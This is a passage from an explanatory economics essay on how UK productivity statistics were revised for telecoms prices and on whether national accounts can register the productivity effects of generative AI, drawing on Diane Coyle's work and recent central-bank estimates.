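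The telecoms deflator mattered more after 2010, though it affected the whole economy far less than it affected telecoms. It raised the industry's estimated annual productivity growth for 1997 to 2018 from 5.7% to over 25%. But telecoms companies sell many of their services to other firms, so lower measured growth at those firms offsets much of the increase.

Suppose a telecoms company sells £10m of services to a bank and £10m to households. The bank sells £100m of its own services to households, and there are no other inputs. A year later all these sums are the same. The old deflator shows no change in telecoms prices, but the new one shows that they have halved, so each £10m now buys twice as much. Measured in the first year's prices, the second year looks like this:

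| | Old deflator | New deflator |
|---|---|---|
| Telecoms company | £10m + £10m = £20m | £20m + £20m = £40m |
| Bank | £100m − £10m = £90m | £100m − £20m = £80m |
| Real GDP | £110m | £120m |

The telecoms company's real output doubles, but the bank now appears to use twice as many inputs to produce the same services. GDP rises only by the extra £10m that goes to households. In the actual accounts, estimated annual growth in finance and insurance for 1998–2007 fell from 7.3% to 5.0%, partly for this reason. The bank's figure could still be too low if better telecoms have improved its services in ways its deflator misses.

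The new deflator also raised telecoms growth before the crisis. In the wider information and communication sector, the 2021 changes raised annual growth by 6.2 percentage points in 1998–2007 and by 5.0 points in 2010–2018. Much of the error therefore existed before the slowdown, as Byrne and colleagues found in the United States. But in telecoms itself, the ONS reports a much smaller slowdown after the changes.

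How much of the revision is due to telecoms is unclear. ESCoE's *Enhancing UK telecoms price statistics*, a 2026 summary of a project Coyle led at the Economic Statistics Centre of Excellence, says the telecoms work added around 0.2% a year to GDP and raised growth in 2018–19 from 1.3% to 1.5%. That is as large as the whole upward revision for 2010–2019, which the ONS attributes to both the telecoms deflator and a new survey of financial firms. Rounding could hide a small contribution from the survey, so both accounts might be roughly right. But 0.2 points is best read as an upper estimate for telecoms. Even if the deflator accounts for all of it, it offsets less than a fifth of the original 1.1-point slowdown.

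### Coyle's other explanations

Coyle puts more weight on how firms use technology than on mismeasurement. In *Why isn't digitalisation improving productivity growth?* (2023), she says that corrections to the prices of telecoms, software and computer chips might not add up to much, but "help chip away at the puzzle". She also doubts Gordon's explanation, because some firms are getting large benefits from digital tools.

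Since the mid-2000s, the most productive 5% or 10% of firms in rich countries have pulled further ahead of the rest. They tend to use more digital technology, and one American study found that digital automation was associated with about 11% higher labour productivity. This does not prove that the tools caused the difference, because well-run firms may be more likely to adopt them. But it suggests that large gains can show up in the data when firms make them, and that the average is low partly because few firms do.

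Coyle compares this with electricity, which took around 50 years to bring its full productivity benefits. Steam-powered factories had several storeys because one or a few engines drove all the machines through a shaft. Electric motors could power each machine separately, but firms had to put up low buildings and rearrange production to take advantage of them. Digital tools also require reorganisation. A retailer that starts collecting detailed sales data gains little until it trains its staff to interpret the data and lets them change orders. Productivity may even fall at first, while the firm pays for the change and people are still learning.

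She adds that the necessary skills are scarce in Britain, and that colleagues pass on much of the know-how without writing it down. Weak competition may slow its spread further. Coyle cites the economist James Bessen, who argues that dominant firms use proprietary software to manage complex operations in ways their rivals cannot match. A shop today cannot buy the system a larger rival has built for itself, whereas a factory owner in 1920 could buy the same electric motors as a competitor.

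## Can the statistics show whether AI is raising growth?

Generative AI, software that produces text, images and code, could bring large gains only after firms reorganise, as electricity did. Coyle and Poquiz (2025), in *Making AI Count*, expect official statistics to show a transformation only after long lags, because statisticians first have to update their classifications, surveys and even some of their concepts.

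### Why AI may register late and badly

Some of the gaps that Coyle and Poquiz describe would leave measured total growth about right and hide only that AI had caused it, while others would make growth look too low.

Household consumption leaves out free chatbots, as it does other free services. But if an employee uses one to write a report that her firm sells, GDP includes the sale without showing the chatbot's contribution. Only a small share of ChatGPT's users paid for it in May 2025, when it had about 15.5 million subscribers to its standard paid plan and an estimated 400 million weekly users. Coyle and Poquiz put the paying share at around 3%, though their figures imply nearly 4%. That share may have changed a lot since, as the number of users has. By May 2026, Google's Gemini app alone had more than 900 million monthly users, according to *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko,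 Strand and colleagues, 2026).

Statisticians also know little about how firms use AI. Two British surveys, from 2023 and 2024, found that about a fifth of firms were using or testing it. Such surveys record whether a firm uses AI, but not how much it spends on it or which tasks it uses it for. A bank that has rebuilt its lending around AI counts the same as a bakery that uses a chatbot to write slogans. Even the share of firms using AI is uncertain. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports Census Bureau data showing that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI by the end of 2025. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports a four-country survey of senior managers from about the same time, in which 69% of businesses said they used it.

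AI that a firm buys is an intermediate input, and existing surveys usually group it with other software. The 2025 SNA names AI as a distinct type of software, but statistical offices still have to collect the data for it. Many firms also get AI inside products they already pay for, such as Microsoft 365, so there is no separate purchase to record. Coyle and Poquiz compare this with steam power. A table of what industries bought and sold would have shown more steam engines going in and more cotton coming out, but not the rise of the factory system. Statisticians would have had to count factories and urban textile workers to see that.

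TFP has a similar limitation, because it doesn't identify what caused a gain. The airline Qantas uses AI to plan routes that burn less fuel, which should raise its TFP, but better management or a faulty price index could produce the same figure.

Missed improvements in quality are more serious because they lower recorded growth, and AI services often improve while their price stays the same. The error is probably still small for AI subscriptions themselves. Suppose households spend 0.1% of GDP on them, and the price of AI of a given quality halves in a year without statisticians noticing. The statisticians would miss a doubling in real consumption of AI, worth 0.1 percentage points of GDP growth. In a country that imports its AI, they would miss even less, because they would also understate real imports.

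Larger errors could arise in the industries that use AI. If AI helps doctors find a cancer earlier, patients gain, but spending on health care need not rise. In MNI's *AI Boom Doesn't Justify Lower Rates*, the economist Jonathan Haskel says official statistics may capture the prices of individual pills but miss improvements in medical services.

Statisticians often value public services at what they cost. Suppose a benefits office spends £100,000 on processing 1,000 claims, and AI cuts the cost to £60,000. The office still processes all 1,000 claims, but its measured output falls by 40% and its measured productivity does not change. Counting claims instead would fix this, but would not capture faster or more accurate decisions.

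### When better technology lowers measured output

Coyle and Poquiz warn that measured output could fall even as people become better off. They use the term "output-saving technical change", from the economists Charles Hulten and Leonard Nakamura, for technology that gives people the same result with less recorded production.

Suppose 1,000 people a year each pay a solicitor £200 for a simple will, which takes two hours to write. AI then makes it possible to produce an equally good will in half an hour, or for clients to write their own with a free chatbot:

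| | Spending | Solicitors' hours | Recorded real output | Output per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | £200,000 | 2,000 | £200,000 | £100 |
| Solicitors use AI and charge £50; price index follows the cost of a will | £50,000 | 500 | £200,000 | £400 |
| Solicitors use AI and charge £50; price index follows their hourly rate | £50,000 | 500 | £50,000 | £100 |
| Clients use a free chatbot | £0 | 0 | £0 | – |

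All 1,000 people get a will in every case, but the statistics record the improvement only if solicitors still sell the wills and the price index tracks the price of the will itself.

When clients write their wills with the chatbot instead of paying solicitors, GDP falls by £200,000. At first the clients' savings equal the solicitors' lost income, so the overall gain is the solicitors' free time, minus the time clients spend on their wills. If the solicitors then produce £200,000 of other services, GDP returns to its old level. People now have both the wills and the extra services, but GDP is no higher than before.

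Output-saving change, in which people replace paid services with free alternatives, would have to be very large to hide an AI boom. To hide one percentage point of growth a year, it would have to replace paid work worth about 1% of GDP every year. That should show up as falling sales and employment among the solicitors, tax advisers and translators who used to do the work.

### AI in the household

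The homemade will is also an example of household production. In *AI, household time, and productivity*, Coyle, Codreanu and Turrell (2026) argue that AI is expanding what people can do for themselves as services they could take over make up more of the economy. Eight such services, including childcare, home healthcare and food services, grew from about 11% of American non-farm employment in 1990 to 15.7% in 2025.

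Their evidence on AI comes from the Google study by Iscenko and colleagues, which Codreanu co-wrote and Coyle advised on. The researchers used Gemini models to sort about 10 million conversations with the Gemini app and Google's AI search into the categories of the American Time Use Survey, in which people record everything they do in a day. More than 86% of the conversations were unrelated to paid work. For the United States, the researchers compared each activity's share of non-work conversations with its share of people's waking time outside work.

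Education's share of conversations was 5.8 times its share of people's time. For government services and civic obligations, the ratio was almost 20. That is little more than one order of magnitude, though Coyle and colleagues describe the gap as several. Eating and drinking's share of time was about 18 times its share of conversations.

These shares show that people look for help mostly with paperwork, study and planning, but they don't measure how many hours people save. Suppose someone spends ten hours a week cooking and six minutes on official forms, and has one chatbot conversation about each. Relative to the time each task takes, she uses AI 100 times as much for the forms. But halving her time on forms would save three minutes, while cutting her cooking time by 5% would save half an hour. AI might also improve her meals without saving her any time.

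Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that they observe use and not results, so they assume a range of time savings. Americans spend about 17.8 hours a week on household work such as cooking, shopping and childcare. At $12.02 an hour, saving 0.5% of that time would be worth $14.9bn a year across all adults, and saving 5% would be worth $149bn. Even the higher figure is less than 1% of American GDP, and the gain would be one-off.

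Some direct evidence comes from the browsing histories of more than 200,000 households between 2021 and 2024. Iscenko and colleagues cite an estimate from browsing data that AI saves 43% to 64% of the time spent on tasks such as looking for things to buy. The Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that ChatGPT users spent the time they saved on leisure, which makes them better off but does not raise GDP. A household account that values unpaid work by the hours it takes would record a fall in output. Coyle and Poquiz expect this problem to grow if robots start doing housework.

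### The measured effect so far

American labour productivity has risen above its pre-pandemic trend since late 2022, and some economists see an effect of AI in the figures. Fortune (2026) reports that Brynjolfsson thinks the productivity take-off is finally visible. He pointed to a revision that cut 2025 job gains from 584,000 to 181,000, which raises output per worker if output is unchanged. The difference is about a quarter of one percent of American employment, so the revision alone adds little support for his view. The economist Alex Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, also sees signs of AI in the revised data.

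Researchers at the Federal Reserve mostly attribute the recent pickup in productivity growth to causes other than AI. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, conclude that AI's effect on aggregate productivity appears small so far, and that the pickup probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI. Cakir Melek and Miller (2026), in *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, find that productivity grew faster in industries that adopted more AI, but that this explains little of the overall change. Carollo and colleagues still think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects. Syverson, writing for the Economic Innovation Group (2026), says it is plausibly the newest general purpose technology, following others such as electricity and the computer.

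The Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026), published on 5 November, also suggests that AI has had a modest effect in Britain. Firms told the Bank that AI had raised their productivity by about 0.5% over three years, which the Bank converts to between 0.1 and 0.2 percentage points a year since early 2024 (Heaton 2026, *Half a per cent in three years*). The firms expect about 0.9 percentage points a year over the next three years. The Bank attributes most of the recent rise in British productivity to firms hiring fewer people, partly because of higher employment costs. New AI activity accounts for just under a fifth of GDP growth since the start of 2026, but this mainly reflects firms developing and installing AI, so it is weak evidence of gains from using it.

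In *Is artificial intelligence making us more productive?*, Batten (2026) compares British industries. Computer programming and consultancy, which includes much of the country's AI production, added 0.10 percentage points a year to productivity growth in 2023–25, up from 0.01 points in 2010–19. But differences in AI adoption explain only about 10% of the variation across industries in how much their contributions to productivity growth changed. Finance uses AI heavily but has lowered productivity, and Batten lists mismeasured output as one possible reason.

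The economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, expects the true effect to remain modest. Computers sped up calculation and the search for information, and people could mostly trust the results. AI produces drafts that may contain plausible mistakes, so somebody has to check them:

net time saved = time saved on the draft − time spent checking it

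A lawyer who needs 60 minutes to write a document saves 25 minutes if AI drafts it in five and checking takes 30. If checking takes an hour, the lawyer would be faster without AI. Frey cites a study in which AI raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14%, and a trial in which it made experienced software developers about 19% slower. The developers used tools from early 2025, and Carollo and colleagues note that newer models can complete longer software tasks. The time saved overall depends on whether checking speeds up as much as drafting does. Frey's case is most convincing in law and medicine, where errors are serious and hard to spot, and weaker for work that people can test automatically.

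### Telling a small effect from an unmeasured one

Recorded productivity growth would be low if AI's effect were small, or if it were large and statisticians missed it. Evidence from outside the national accounts can help distinguish these cases. The Bank of England's 0.5% figure comes from managers' own estimates, so a faulty deflator cannot have lowered it directly. If AI had made firms much more productive, managers would probably have noticed. Firms in the same survey also report almost no effect on employment, which is some evidence against a large shift of paid work into the home.

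But managers may overlook benefits that go to their customers, and they may misjudge their own gains. Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report in *AI, Productivity, and Work* that perceived gains were larger than measured ones in their survey of American executives. According to Fortune (2026), Federal Reserve researchers have attributed such a gap to "delayed output realizations", meaning that the benefits have yet to reach indicators such as revenue. Wishful thinking or quality improvements that the measures miss could produce the same gap.

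Coyle and Poquiz propose several new indicators, and four of them would help here:

| Indicator | If the effect is small | If the effect is large but unrecorded |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce | Finished work takes about as long as before, once people have checked it | Work takes much less time, but recorded output per hour hardly rises |
| Task data | Workers use AI for few tasks, or spend the time saved on checking | AI does many tasks, and workers use the time to improve the service |
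| Time use at home | Unpaid hours and spending on paid services barely change | People do more for themselves in less time, and buy fewer services |
| Quality-adjusted prices | Prices fall about as fast as in official indices | Prices fall much faster than in official indices |

Time to produce is the most direct test of Frey's argument because it can include the time spent checking. But it has to cover the whole process. A laboratory that designs a drug in a week instead of a year gains much less if the clinical trials still take as long as before.

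Data on the tasks workers do would show changes that job titles don't. Coyle and Poquiz give the example of a newspaper that uses AI to write routine stories while a smaller staff edits and checks them. Official statistics put journalists and newspaper editors in the same occupation, so they would show fewer people working in it but not the shift from writing to editing.

Time-use surveys can detect only fairly large effects. Most activities in the American survey shifted by around five minutes a day over two decades. Cutting household work by 5% would free almost eight minutes a day, which ought to be noticeable, but cutting it by 0.5% would free less than one minute.

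Coyle and Poquiz suggest using customer ratings and performance benchmarks to adjust prices for quality. But ratings may stay flat as people get used to better service, and a model's benchmark score can rise much faster than its value to users. Pricing AI by the amount of text it produces would have the same problem as pricing telecoms by unit of data, since a page of idle chat would count as much as a page of medical advice.

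Private companies hold much of the data for these indicators, so Coyle and Poquiz want them to share it with statistical offices under rules that protect privacy.

### AI's share of future growth

Coyle does not expect better statistics to reveal an economic miracle. In the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026), she responds to scenarios from the AI company Anthropic in which GDP grows by 2.4%, 5.4% or 15.4% a year. An economy doubles in about 29 years at the lowest rate and in under five at the highest.

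Coyle argues that a transformative technology becomes so cheap that it eventually makes up only a small part of the economy. Between the mid-19th and late 20th centuries, the working time needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to under half a second. Electricity generation is now only about 2% of British GDP and printing 0.5%, although a modern economy could not do without them.

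The share matters because GDP growth is roughly the average growth of all products, weighted by what people spend on them. An industry that grows by 20% a year adds 10 percentage points to growth if it makes up half the economy, but only 0.4 points if it makes up 2%. When an industry's share is that small, growth depends mostly on the rest of the economy. Coyle thinks this growth will come from problems people still want solved, and predicts that value will shift towards human relationships, trust and perhaps handmade things.

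This is consistent with her case about measurement. If AI becomes free or very cheap, it could transform daily life while adding little to recorded growth. The low figure would be partly due to a gap in the statistics, as with the homemade wills, and partly accurate, because once something is abundant, a little more of it is worth very little.

Whether Coyle is right about very fast growth depends on how closely AI resembles electricity. AI's share of spending will shrink only if its price falls faster than its use grows. People also still did most work after electricity spread, whereas AI might eventually do research, build houses and care for the elderly, leaving few slow-growing activities to limit overall growth. Coyle expects people to value human work more when machines' output is almost free, but the history of printing and lighting doesn't show how much more. Electricity's small share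 of spending today also doesn't show how much it added to growth while it was spreading. Her argument gives a good reason to doubt that AI could keep growth at 15% for long, but it does not rule out a decade of unusually fast growth first.
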